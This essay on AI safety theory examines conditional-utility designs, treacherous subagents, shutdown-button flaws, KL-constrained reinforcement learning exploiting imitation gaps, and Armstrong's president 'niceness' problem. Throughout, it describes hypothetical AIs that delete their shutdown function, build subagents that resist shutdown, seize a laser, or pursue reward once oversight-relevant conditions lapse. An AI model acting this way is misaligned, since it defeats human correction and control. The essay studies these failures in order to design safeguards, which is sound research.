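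A reader of *False thermodynamic miracles* described a device that would slightly improve the AI's results if the miracle happened and destroy the Earth if it didn't. Suppose the improvement is worth 1 point and losing the Earth costs 1,000,000. An ordinary AI that was 99.9% sure of the miracle would still refuse to use the device, because it would expect to lose about 999 points:

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −999

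An AI with constant utility outside C would use it, even while correctly believing that the Earth would almost certainly be destroyed.

A treacherous robot is also more dangerous than an Alice whose own actions all tie. Suppose it takes ten steps to seize the laser, with four options at each step and only one that works. If Alice chose at random, it would get all ten steps right about once in a million attempts, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Real programs may not break ties at random, but a tie gives Alice no reason to keep working towards the same result. The robot does have a reason, even though Alice was indifferent about which robot to build, because the robot's own objective ranks the outcomes when Bob is on. It can plan all ten steps, correct its mistakes and resist anyone who tries to stop it.

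Restricting what Alice knows doesn't solve the problem. *The President didn't die* points out that an AI can make a single decision to build a second AI that finds out whether C is true and acts differently in each case. Alice can make that decision without knowing anything about Bob's current state.

Alice might still build the careful robot, for two reasons. The treacherous robot needs extra instructions for when Bob is on, and writing them takes work. Also, even with Bob off, Alice can't foresee everything a robot will meet, so Alice has a reason to build one that is safe in a wide range of situations.

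If Alice is a neural network, the easiest subagent to make is a copy of itself. Giving the copy different goals without damaging its abilities would probably require a new round of training, and Alice would then face its own problem of getting an AI to do what it wants. An exact copy would have Alice's utility function, so it would be indifferent to what happened when Bob was on and would have no goal of its own to pursue then, though it might act strangely if it saw Bob.

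These are reasons to expect harmful robots to be less common, but they don't give Alice a reason to reject one that happens to take few resources to build. Alice might build a guard robot that removes anything moving near the laser. The guard would clear away birds and blowing rubbish while Bob is off, but if Bob were on, it would attack Bob, even though its program never mentions Bob.

### New agents and shutdown buttons

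An AI with a shutdown button can have the same flaw, because it might build a subagent that works well until somebody presses the button. The AI could even shut itself down on command but leave behind a program that keeps pursuing the AI's old goal.

Designers could try to penalise the AI for building agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues consider such penalties generally unsatisfactory, because an AI that has an incentive to avoid correction will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The objection is weaker for Alice, because it has little or no incentive to make its robots dangerous. But the designers would still have to specify which robots are unsafe when Bob is on.

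Compensation has a related weakness. In Armstrong's proposed shutdown version, pressing the button adds a correction to the AI's score. The correction equals the best score the AI could have expected from normal work, minus the best shutdown score it can still get. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found that this correction can remove the AI's reason to keep its shutdown function.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and a proper shutdown is worth 8. The correction adds 2 points for a shutdown, so the AI expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. If the AI deletes its shutdown function, its best shutdown score falls to −50, but the correction rises to 60 and the total is still 10. If deleting the function also makes normal work slightly more efficient, the AI gains by deleting it.

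If the AI instead judged its future by today's correction, it would disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different one. It would then have a reason to interfere with them.

In other designs, the AI has an incentive to build agents that resist shutdown. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* considers an AI that pursues one goal until somebody presses its button and a different goal afterwards. Before then, the AI might create child agents that pursue the first goal and resist shutdown, because they would achieve more of that goal.

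The proposed solution is to build the AI from two decision-makers, one for each goal, and let it act only when both agree. The decision-maker with the shutdown goal could then veto the child agents. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* leaves open how to divide bargaining power between the two, which affects how far the AI pursues each goal. To use this approach, Alice would need a second decision-maker with a goal for the worlds where Bob is on, and her designers don't know how to write that goal.

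## Is having no reason to behave well as dangerous as having a reason to behave badly?

*High impact from low impact, continued* considers what happens if an AI's low impact when the condition is true doesn't carry over to when it is false. Armstrong calls this "not bad optimisation pressure, just an absence of optimisation pressure", and warns that it could still be dangerous. The danger depends on what determines the AI's behaviour when its objective doesn't.

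### Unoptimised and anti-optimised agents

Optimisation pressure is the degree to which an objective or a training process favours some outcomes over others. Suppose Alice's objective gives these scores to three outcomes when Bob is on:

| Outcome | Absent pressure | Bad pressure | Anti-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Alice does a modest job | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Alice takes over the laser | 5 | 10 | −100 |

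If Alice has no reason to behave well, all three outcomes score equally, whereas a reason to behave badly makes takeover score highest. An anti-optimised design gives Alice a reason to hold back by scoring large changes to the world lower than modest action.

Armstrong drew this contrast when writing about satisficers, which are agents that accept a good enough result. Armstrong argued that nothing penalises a satisficer for transforming the world, even though its drive to do so is limited. This was a reply to the common expectation that satisficers are safe because they don't try to get as much as possible.

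His example is an agent that values paperclips, is satisfied with one, and can make one by pressing a button. The agent could press the button and stop. Before pressing it, the agent could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. It could also rewrite itself to maximise some unrelated goal, provided the rewritten agent would still press the button. All of these plans produce the paperclip, so they all meet the agent's standard.

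One reader pointed out that satisficers are hard to analyse. A maximiser looks for the best move, so people who understand the problem can often work out what it will do. A satisficer takes the first good enough move it finds, so its choice depends on how it searches. A system with no reason to behave well can therefore be harder to predict than one with a reason to behave badly, even when it is less harmful.

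Another reader suggested rewarding the AI for using few processor cycles, so that it would have a reason to be lazy. But starting a subagent takes very few cycles, and the subagent can then do the work. Armstrong thought this was why anti-optimised designs are so difficult. Besides removing a drive to transform the world, designers have to add pressure against transforming it, and that pressure has to work against every route the AI could take.

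### One harmful action in ten

Suppose Alice can choose from ten actions in an uncovered situation, and one of them is harmful. If the objective ranks all ten equally and Alice picks at random, she causes harm 10% of the time. If the objective ranks the harmful action highest, even by a millionth of a point, she causes harm every time. An anti-optimised Alice never causes harm.

The safety advantage of choosing at random shrinks as Alice makes more choices. If each choice has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in n choices is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% at the seventh choice and 99% at the 44th. But if the harm requires several correct choices in a row, as in the ten-step seizure of the laser, the advantage grows.

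The figure of 10% also depends on how the programmers list the actions. Suppose the ten actions include waiting and attacking Bob, and only the attack is harmful. If the programmers replace "wait" with 91 different waiting times, the list has 100 entries and the chance of harm falls to 1%. If they instead keep the single "wait" and replace the attack with 91 ways of attacking Bob, the chance of harm rises to 91%. Alice's physical abilities are the same in both versions, so even a random choice can make harm likely.

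### What breaks a tie

Theoretical work often doesn't specify how an agent chooses between actions it values equally. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) defines an agent that takes the action with the highest expected value, "with ties broken arbitrarily". A working program has to break ties in some particular way.

When all the actions have the same score, their order may decide which one the program chooses. A program that switches only for a higher score keeps the first action on its list, but one that also switches for an equal score ends up with the last. With an alphabetical list, the first program would choose "attack" and the second "wait", although the two differ by a single symbol.

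An AI with no reason to prefer one action over another may continue with a plan it made earlier. Suppose Alice is driving towards the laser when it learns that Bob is on. Every action now has the same score, so if Alice changes plans only when a new one scores higher, it will keep driving. This could be harmless, because the plan was made for a world mostly like this one, but Alice no longer has any reason to brake if Bob steps into the road.

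A secondary goal could be more dangerous than indifference alone. Suppose designers deduct a few points for the electricity Alice uses, whether or not C holds, and Alice can save 0.01 points by drawing power from a hospital's supply instead of its own battery. When C holds, the impact penalty for disturbing the hospital is 5 points, so Alice uses its battery. When C is false, the main objective is constant and the impact penalty no longer matters. Both options then score the same on the main objective, so the 0.01 points break the tie and Alice takes the hospital's power, even though nobody gave it a preference for harming hospitals.

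A comment on an early proposal for reduced-impact AI makes a broader version of this argument. The proposal would penalise an AI for making the world differ from how it would be after some "null action", such as doing nothing. The commenter worried that almost any action could bring a huge penalty because of the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow until they change the weather. The AI would then always choose something the penalty treats as equivalent to the null action, but it could still choose details such as exactly when its answer appears on a screen and what radiation its circuits give off. The commenter expected the AI to use these choices to serve whatever other goals it had. If the answer could appear at any of 1,000 moments, for example, the timing alone could carry about 10 bits of information.

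Another participant replied that the penalty would compare the AI's own predictions, and that moving a few electrons hardly changes the probability of any particular event. If so, the AI could act without a huge penalty. But it could still exploit anything the penalty ignored, so the reply doesn't answer that part of the objection.

An AI with a secondary goal might also have a reason to become less aimless. One commenter in another discussion suggested that if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove behaviour that serves no goal. This could apply to an Alice that saves electricity in every world, but not to an Alice whose utility is constant outside C, because that Alice would gain nothing there by becoming more organised.

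### Pressure from the covered case

An objective can push an AI towards harm when condition C is false, even if the objective doesn't rank any of the outcomes in that case. This happens when the AI has to act before C is settled.

Suppose action A is worth 1.00 if C holds and causes a disaster if it doesn't. Action B is worth 0.99 if C holds and does no harm otherwise. C has a probability of one in a million, and the AI's utility is constant when C is false. The constant cancels, as in the noisy-gas design, and leaves

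EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.000001 × (1.00 − 0.99) = 0.00000001

The AI chooses A, and the disaster follows with 99.9999% probability. Like the AI that would use the Earth-destroying device, it knows this. But it isn't seeking the disaster, and would choose B if B were worth 1.01 under C.

If the objective deducted even a millionth of a point for a disaster outside C, the AI would choose B. But to make that deduction, the designers would need the kind of definition they lacked.

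This kind of pressure can be much worse than a random choice, because safeguards usually have drawbacks. Suppose Alice can choose among 1,000 plans, and 100 of them would harm Bob if Bob were on. If a plan's score under C is unrelated to whether it would harm Bob, Alice's favourite plan has a 10% chance of being harmful. But suppose the 900 safe plans fit Alice with a padded bumper, the 100 harmful ones don't, and the plans are otherwise equally good. When Bob is off, the bumper adds weight without any benefit, so Alice always picks one of the 100 plans that leave it off.

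The same pressure can produce good behaviour. The asteroid plan relies on it to get the correct x-coordinate from Alice. The result depends on whether the actions that score best under C happen to be safe when C is false.

### When an AI can leave the covered case

As with the shutdown button, an AI that can affect C may have a reason to make it false. That reason may be stronger if the AI's objective still ranks outcomes when C is false, because the AI can then pursue the outcomes it prefers without the restrictions that apply when C is true.

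Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a version of this problem in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an AI to get more reward. Rewards are usually imperfect, so developers often keep the AI close to a "base policy" that predicts what people would do. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the AI and the base policy give to action a,

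KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / β(a))

If the AI always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. Limiting the AI's divergence from trusted people would therefore rule out anything those people would never do.

But the base policy only imitates those people. Suppose they never disable Bob, but the imitation disables him 0.5% of the time. An AI that also disables Bob 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the people. The imitation may be very accurate by the usual measure, since the people's divergence from it is only about 0.005 nats.

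The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The condition C is that some event E has never happened. While C holds, the imitator can learn from what people have done, but once E happens, it has no examples of what people do afterwards.

The proof adds a clause to any model of human behaviour, "after E, follow a policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward". Before E, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, so no earlier data can count against it. It is less likely only because its program is longer. If the clause takes Δ bits, the imitator must give the new model at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives some probability to the reward-seeking policy, and an RL agent can adopt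 that policy while diverging from the imitator by roughly Δ bits.

Δ is the total length of the programs needed to describe the goal, the event and a number used to check that the policy is good enough, plus a constant. If Δ were 30 bits, the share would be about one in a billion, and following the policy would use about 21 nats of the agent's allowance. It would use this amount only once, however long it carried on. The agent could wait for something simple and unprecedented to happen, then pursue reward in ways the trusted people never would. If it could cause such an event itself, it might not have to wait, although an unusual action would use some of the allowance too.

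More data helps only a little. As the simplest events happen, describing the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes a longer program, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the program's length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this slow growth, they compare the simplest new thing to happen to someone in the past month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life.

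The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists within the limit, but not that ordinary training would find it, and no real system can run the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An RL agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. Unmodified Mixtral also served as the base policy. Each agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

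With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into each conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of them moving towards silence and succeeded only some of the time. In both cases, it used most of the nats at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence.

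A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers would repeatedly ignore remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred unmodified Mixtral's teacher to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

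This experiment directly compares having no reason to behave well with having a reason to behave badly. Mixtral had no goal of making teachers silent, and conversations sampled from it would rarely include a silent teacher. The RL agent searched for that rare behaviour and made it routine. The gap in the imitation was almost harmless until an optimiser was added, which could easily exploit it.

The evidence is limited. The researchers ran three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to get much reward. No unprecedented event occurred in the conversations. Silence probably earned the most reward, but it is a simple policy regardless of its reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that highly rewarded policies have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the full theorem.

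Readers discussing *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how general the problem is. One argued that if an AI can tell what will earn reward in a new situation, it can probably also tell what normal behaviour would be there, although normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Another replied that an AI can judge reward in a wider range of new situations than it can judge normal behaviour, just as people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. If that is right, an agent may often know what its reward favours in a situation where it can't tell what a person would do. A third reader compared the result to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which an optimiser finds a tiny change to a picture that produces a large error.

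### Making the uncovered case unattractive

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the trusted people. Suppose three plausible models put the probability that people would disable Bob at 5%, 1% and 0%. An ordinary imitator that weighted them equally would put it at 2%, and an agent could then disable Bob every time using only 3.9 nats of its budget. The pessimistic imitator puts it at 0%, so no finite budget would let the agent disable him.

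The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that the agent asks a person for help. As it learns, it asks less often. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this imitator, so they couldn't test it. A reader on LessWrong objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants the AI to do something people can't.

Ebtekar and Cohen go further and give the agent a reason to avoid novelty, which makes their design closer to an anti-optimised one. In reality, the agent's rewards always lie between 0 and 1. But its model of the world allows for a very bad reward, −L, that has never occurred. In familiar situations, long experience has taught the agent that −L is unlikely. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow for ever. If it gives that possibility a probability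 p, its expected value V can be no higher than

V ≤ (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1)

The agent hands control to a trusted "mentor", which could be a person or another AI, whenever V is −1 or lower. If p is one in 1,000, an L of 1,999 is enough to trigger the handover. The agent also considers V before it acts, so it avoids actions that would lead to a handover.

The preference for short programs now helps the designers. It kept the imitator from ruling out that people might start seeking reward after a simple new event, and here it keeps the agent from ruling out that a simple new event might lead to disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy will never be the first to cause a given event. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, so complicated catastrophes need an enormous L. Designers don't have to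 write down the catastrophe, but they must trust the mentors not to cause it.

The agent avoids good novelty as well as bad. It couldn't be the first to achieve a simply described result that no mentor can achieve, even if everyone wanted it. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen haven't tested an approximation. They add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

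### When aimlessness is harmless

There is a good case that an AI with no reason to behave well is less dangerous than one with a reason to behave badly. Most large changes to the world take many steps, and something usually goes wrong along the way. An aimless agent has no reason to fix the problem, so a design that makes a hostile agent aimless may remove most of the danger.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer some evidence that current AI systems often fail aimlessly. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias and variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. A model whose answers scatter has variance. They then calculated the share of error that comes from scatter, which they call error-incoherence:

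error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were again more incoherent. When Sonnet 4 was asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer in nearly every sample.

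Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AIs will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high share of variance needn't be reassuring. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, but that wouldn't show that it has no harmful goal. Suppose an AI makes 999 careless mistakes and one serious attempt to seize the laser. The mistakes make up 99.9% of its failures, but the single attempt may matter more than all of them. The post also says the research more or less assumes away AIs that hide their goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess"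 paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion even if we accept the definition of incoherence.

The measurements also concern trained models that were trying to answer questions, and Alice's aimlessness has a different cause. When C is false, Alice may plan as well as before but have nothing to plan for. She could then use that ability to pursue any small goal that survives outside C. An AI that fails because it loses track of long tasks would be less able to pursue a goal even if it had one.

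The optimistic view is strongest when harm takes a long series of coordinated steps, all of them fall in the uncovered case, and no secondary goal breaks the ties. It is weaker if Alice made important choices before C was settled, because pressure from the covered case may already have removed the safeguards or produced a subagent with goals of its own. It is also weaker if one action is enough to cause harm. If a million copies of Alice each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of pressing the wrong button, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

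Some harms can happen without any action. Suppose Alice controls the pump that cools a reactor, and the pump needs the right command every minute. If Alice chooses among ten commands at random, it will send the right one about once every ten minutes.

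## Why does good behaviour not simply carry over to the other case?

None of this would matter if an AI that behaved well when C was true also behaved well when C was false. In *Help needed nice AIs and presidential deaths*, Armstrong posed a problem to test whether designers could make this happen. On the coming 1 April, the US president may or may not die of natural causes. The designers have somehow built an AI that will be "nice" if the president dies that day, so C is the president's death. They don't know what the AI will do if the president lives, and it might be dangerous. The task is to make the AI nice in that case too, without defining "nice".

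The problem grew out of Armstrong's work on low impact. In his follow-up post, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, he describes "nice" as slightly disguised reduced impact and admits that the problem turned out to be much harder than expected.

### A death that everyone hears about

Armstrong wanted a public event with large but not overwhelming effects, somewhere between the beat of a butterfly's wing and an asteroid impact. In the noisy-gas design, C at first changes only what comes out of a wire, so an AI can act as if C were true without changing its other beliefs about the world. A president's death, by contrast, changes the front pages, the flags, the stock market and who commands the armed forces. One reader suggested a thermodynamic miracle that turned the vice president into a copy of the president. Armstrong replied that he had deliberately chosen an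 event for which the necessary miracle would be extremely hard to define.

Good behaviour might not carry over by itself, because the same action can be good in one case and bad in the other. Suppose the vice president will start a nuclear war on gaining power but is otherwise harmless. If the president dies, launching a coup on 2 April is good because it prevents the war. If the president lives, the same coup overthrows a peaceful government for no reason.

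Several different rules would lead the AI to launch that coup:

| Rule the AI follows | President dies on 1 April | President serves the full term | President resigns in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a coup on 2 April | Coup prevents war | Pointless coup | Pointless coup in April |
| Launch a coup if the vice president takes office | Coup prevents war | No coup | Coup prevents war |
| Launch a coup if the president dies | Coup prevents war | No coup | No coup, and war follows |

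If the president dies, the AI does the same thing under all three rules, so we can't tell from its good behaviour which rule it has. Only the rule about the vice president taking office works in every column.

A reader of the original problem proposed that the programmers add a check on whether the president was dead, so that the AI would cancel the coup if the president was alive. That gives the rule in the bottom row, which fails to stop the war if the president resigns. Armstrong replied that the coup was only an example. Programmers can patch it once they know about it, but they can't foresee every other case of the same kind.

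### Hiding the truth from the AI

If the AI acts badly because it treats the two cases differently, designers could try forbidding it to take C into account. The AI would then have to choose without considering whether the president had died or survived.

But the AI could use something else that almost always goes with the president's death, such as news reports. Suppose two newspapers each wrongly report whether the president is alive one day in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. Both are wrong about one day in a million, so an AI that reads both can behave almost exactly as if it had checked C. The designers could ban newspapers too, but they would also have to ban flags, share prices, the vice president's new address and any combination of events that would be very unlikely if the president were alive.

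In *High impact from low impact, continued*, Armstrong had considered a stricter ban, under which a robot's program may not mention the condition even implicitly. To test for implicit mentions, he imagined a superintelligence trying to work out from the AI's output that the condition mattered. He thought the idea was promising but still had flaws.

Even a perfect ban on using information about the president wouldn't solve the president problem. The ban would allow the dangerous rule, "launch a coup on 2 April", because it uses no such information. It would remove the safe rule about the vice president taking office, since a vice president who takes over on 1 April has probably done so because the president died. An AI that acts the same way in both cases may therefore be acting well in only one of them.

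Another option is to make the AI believe that the president died, whatever evidence it sees. It should then stay nice, because it will always believe that C is true.

But the AI will see a living president on television, and it has to explain this somehow. Suppose it considers two explanations. In one, a few aides have hired a lookalike. In the other, a vast conspiracy controls the press, the government and the hospitals. The AI starts out thinking the small plot 1,000 times as likely. It investigates, knowing that a search would expose the small plot 90% of the time and the vast one only 10% of the time. Each search that finds nothing multiplies the odds in favour of the vast conspiracy by 9:

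0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Four failed searches shift the odds by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, in favour of the vast conspiracy. It is now more than six times as likely as the small plot, and the AI is about 87% sure of it. An ordinary investigator would have decided by now that the president was alive, but this AI can't, so each failed search makes it more confident that the conspiracy is vast. If someone shows it evidence that would be impossible to fake under the laws of physics, it will conclude that those laws are wrong.

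Alice could plan around a hoax without believing in it, but the president AI believes in its conspiracy. Its behaviour may even be good in the world it believes in, where exposing the plotters could be a public service, but in the real world it would be harassing the president's staff.

One reader suggested using the false belief only briefly. If designers had a test that could predict whether an AI would stay nice, they might find that it needed to believe in the death for only an hour. They could isolate the AI for that hour, then show it the truth. The same reader acknowledged that an AI that stayed nice only while it believed in the death could stop being nice as soon as it learned otherwise.

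### Editing the AI's picture of the world

The AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey imagined a way to avoid the conspiracies. The AI would keep many models of the world and update them normally, so its beliefs would stay accurate. Just before it made a prediction, something would change "the president lived" to "the president died" in each model.

Changing whether the condition holds can make a model describe a completely different world, even if it changes only one entry in the model's long list of data. Suppose nuclear war is certain if the president dies. An AI that acts as if the president has died will learn correct facts about the peaceful world around it but still act as if it were in a nuclear wasteland.

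Armstrong sends this AI to a flower show, where it overhears someone complaining about how hard it is to grow roses in southern Quebec and concludes that the soil there must be poor. In the world it acts on, Quebec is a protectorate of the Third God-Emperor of America. The AI infers that the protectorate must have been exaggerating its harvests, and it decides to write to the God-Emperor to recommend abandoning the protectorate.

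This design treats evidence differently from the one with the false belief. Suppose the war would have left Paris a smoking crater. An AI that refuses to believe the president is alive sees the busy streets and decides that somebody has hidden the crater behind fake buildings. Dewey's AI takes the streets at face value and uses them as information about the crater. If it sees an army barracks, it starts digging under the "rubble" to see whether any of the barracks remains.

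A reader's suggestion has a similar weakness. The designers would ask the AI what a version of itself would advise if it lived in a world where the president had died, hoping that because this version is nice, its advice would be too. But that version has a motive to be nice only in worlds where the president died, and it might not know what "nice" means in other worlds.

Under Dewey's proposal, the designers must decide how much else to change along with C. If they change nothing else, the model contains a dead president giving a speech. If they also change everything that follows from the death, the model contains a nuclear war. To choose something in between, they would have to decide which consequences matter for good behaviour without having a definition of good behaviour.

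### Using only the consequences

Armstrong next tried a Bayes net, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly influences. An arrow might run from the president's death to "a warmonger is in office", and another from there to "nuclear war". The AI could base its decisions on these downstream facts and never on C itself.

This looks promising because the safe rule from the table has this form. The AI launches a coup if a warmonger is in office, whatever put the warmonger there. A general argument also seems to support it. If the AI acts nicely under C for every combination of downstream facts, and C can affect its decisions only through those facts, then the same facts should lead to the same nice decision when C is false.

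But the AI could decide to build a subagent that checks for itself whether C is true, like Alice's treacherous robot. The designers have restricted which facts the AI uses to make a decision, but not the effects of that decision.

The general argument also assumes that every combination of facts can come up under C. Three yes-or-no facts make eight combinations, but if the warmonger always takes office when the president dies, only four are possible under C. "Always launch a coup" would then count as nice under C. When the president lives, the world will nearly always be in one of the other four combinations, where nobody knows how the AI behaves. Armstrong acknowledged this gap in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. A perfectly nice AI would behave well in any combination, but real designers could hope only for one that behaved well in the combinations they expected.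 Combinations that almost never come up when the president dies may be common when the president lives.

The last of the six attempts applies the restriction to the AI's values instead of its decisions, so the AI scores each world only by downstream facts. This deals with the subagent problem, because an AI that values peace has a reason not to build a subagent that would start a war, whether or not the president is dead.

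It works only if the downstream facts are sensible ones. "Nuclear war" sounds sensible because Armstrong described it in ordinary words. The rule would equally allow a fact W, defined as "nuclear war if the president died, and peace if the president lived". Suppose the AI loses 100 points whenever W is true:

| | Nuclear war | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| President died | −100 | 0 |
| President lived | 0 | −100 |

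This AI works for peace if the president dies, and no test in that world could distinguish it from an AI that simply hates war. If the president lives, however, it gains 100 points by starting a war. So when C is false, there is optimisation pressure towards harm, rather than no pressure at all. The AI's values still satisfy the rule because they never mention C directly.

No sensible programmer would write down W, but the concepts an AI learns for itself don't come with names. Designers who study one of them only in worlds where the president died could label it "nuclear war" when it is really W. Armstrong connected W to "grue", a colour invented by philosophers, and in *Grue bleen and natural categories* proposed a statistical test for excluding such concepts.

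### Why all six attempts fail

Many rules produce good behaviour when C is true but disagree about what to do when C is false. Examples are the three rules about the coup and the two ways of scoring nuclear war. Designers can restrict what the AI knows, believes or values, but each restriction in the six attempts still allows some rule that is nice when C is true and harmful when C is false, or causes strange behaviour of its own.

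The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of facts involved. Suppose an AI's values depend on ten yes-or-no facts. Each could be an ordinary fact, such as whether there is a nuclear war, or a version like W that swaps yes and no when the president lives. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of values. They are all identical if the president dies, but 1,023 of them contain at least one swapped fact.

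As with Alice's 64 policies, the count doesn't show how likely harm is. One reader compared niceness under C to a pencil balanced on its tip. It could be an accident of the starting conditions, in which case a small change would end it.

The same ambiguity arises in machine learning. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Armstrong gave a simple example. A program learns to sort images that contain two handwritten digits, one above the other. Every image shows either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". The program could use hundreds of features, while people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. Each small piece of either digit, such as the upper left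 curve of the top zero, is enough to get every label right.

Many unlabelled images with a zero above a one can teach the program that the top and bottom digits sometimes disagree, and that this is the distinction to worry about. The images don't show which digit should decide the label. In the president problem, a description of ordinary life with the president alive could similarly show the AI that 2 April can arrive without the vice president taking office, so "launch a coup on 2 April" and "launch a coup if the vice president takes office" are different rules. The description wouldn't show which rule is nice, so the AI would have to learn that from something else.

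### Would anyone recognise a correct answer?

One commenter on *Help needed nice AIs and presidential deaths* thought the problem was ill-posed because it didn't specify which modifications to the AI would count as "extending the niceness". Armstrong replied that he was trying to work this out, and that the challenge was to do it without defining niceness at all.

The commenter replied that the objection concerned the people who judge whether an answer is right, not how to explain niceness to the AI's programmers. If the judges don't know what "extending niceness" means, they can't know whether any proposed answer does it. Armstrong said he thought designers could extend niceness without knowing what it meant in this sense, and that he was working on a solution. The commenter granted that they might succeed by luck, but asked how they would ever know. The commenter added that someone who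 knew what niceness was might still not know what counted as extending it.

In the asteroid plan, Alice would withhold its coordinate when Bob was on if its low impact carried over in full. Armstrong wanted Alice to keep sending the correct coordinate while avoiding other large effects. When a reader of *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* called these aims contradictory, Armstrong agreed that they were in tension once both AIs were on. He was trying to extend only some parts of Alice's good behaviour, and the phrase "extend the niceness" doesn't specify which.

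Still, the problem is meaningful even without a definition of niceness, because people can recognise failures such as a pointless coup or an AI digging for barracks in the middle of Paris. Armstrong could tell that all six attempts failed because he recognised their bad results. Designers can reject a proposal this way, but they can't confirm one, since a proposal that handles every known counterexample may fail on the next. A safety guarantee needs confirmation, so the commenter's objection stands on this point.

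Armstrong could get around this problem by finding a property that designers can check without judging niceness, along with an argument that any AI with this property stays nice. The requirement that values depend only on downstream facts was an attempt at this. Designers could have checked it, but W showed that the argument was wrong.

He defended a more modest position in *Value generalisation theory of change* in 2026. His example is the instruction to follow "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human", which he thinks has a meaning even though nobody can define it formally for every possible future. There may be no single best way to follow it in a strange situation, but many ways are terrible and some are clearly better than others. If that is right, any answer from the acceptable group would do for the president problem, though people would still have to judge which answers belong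 there.

On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, had pressed Armstrong on how to exclude the terrible ones. Filan imagined a person who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that grows almost every day, reaches a certain length, and wants a low balance after that. Until then, this person behaves just like someone who always wants a high balance. Armstrong said that an AI should ignore a reversal like this unless there is some evidence for it, such as the person having talked about cashing out at that point.

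This rule is reasonable for the blockchain, because almost nobody thinks the blockchain's length affects what people want from their savings. The rule is harder to apply to the president. An AI that avoids reversing its action launches the coup whether or not the president dies, while one that avoids reversing its aim of preventing war has to change its action. Designers who know that the aim matters more than the action will choose correctly, but they will have used some of the knowledge of niceness that the problem was meant to do without. Armstrong accepted that people use their own judgement to decide which changes are relevant.

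He also suggested that an AI could act cautiously when it can't tell which extension is right, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores that the different extensions give. This works reasonably well if the extensions merely want different things, because a very low score from any of them drags down the total. An AI unsure whether to value human flourishing or paperclips would produce plenty of both. But suppose it is unsure whether to penalise nuclear war or W, and the president lives. If p is the chance of peace, one extension scores the outcome p and the other scores it 1 − p, so the AI maximises

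ln(p) + ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.99, the total is about −4.6. At p = 0.5, it reaches its highest possible value, about −1.4, so the AI would aim for an even chance of nuclear war. Armstrong called the method a placeholder and said that it doesn't really work for values that are direct opposites.

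## Can a test for natural categories extend the guarantee?

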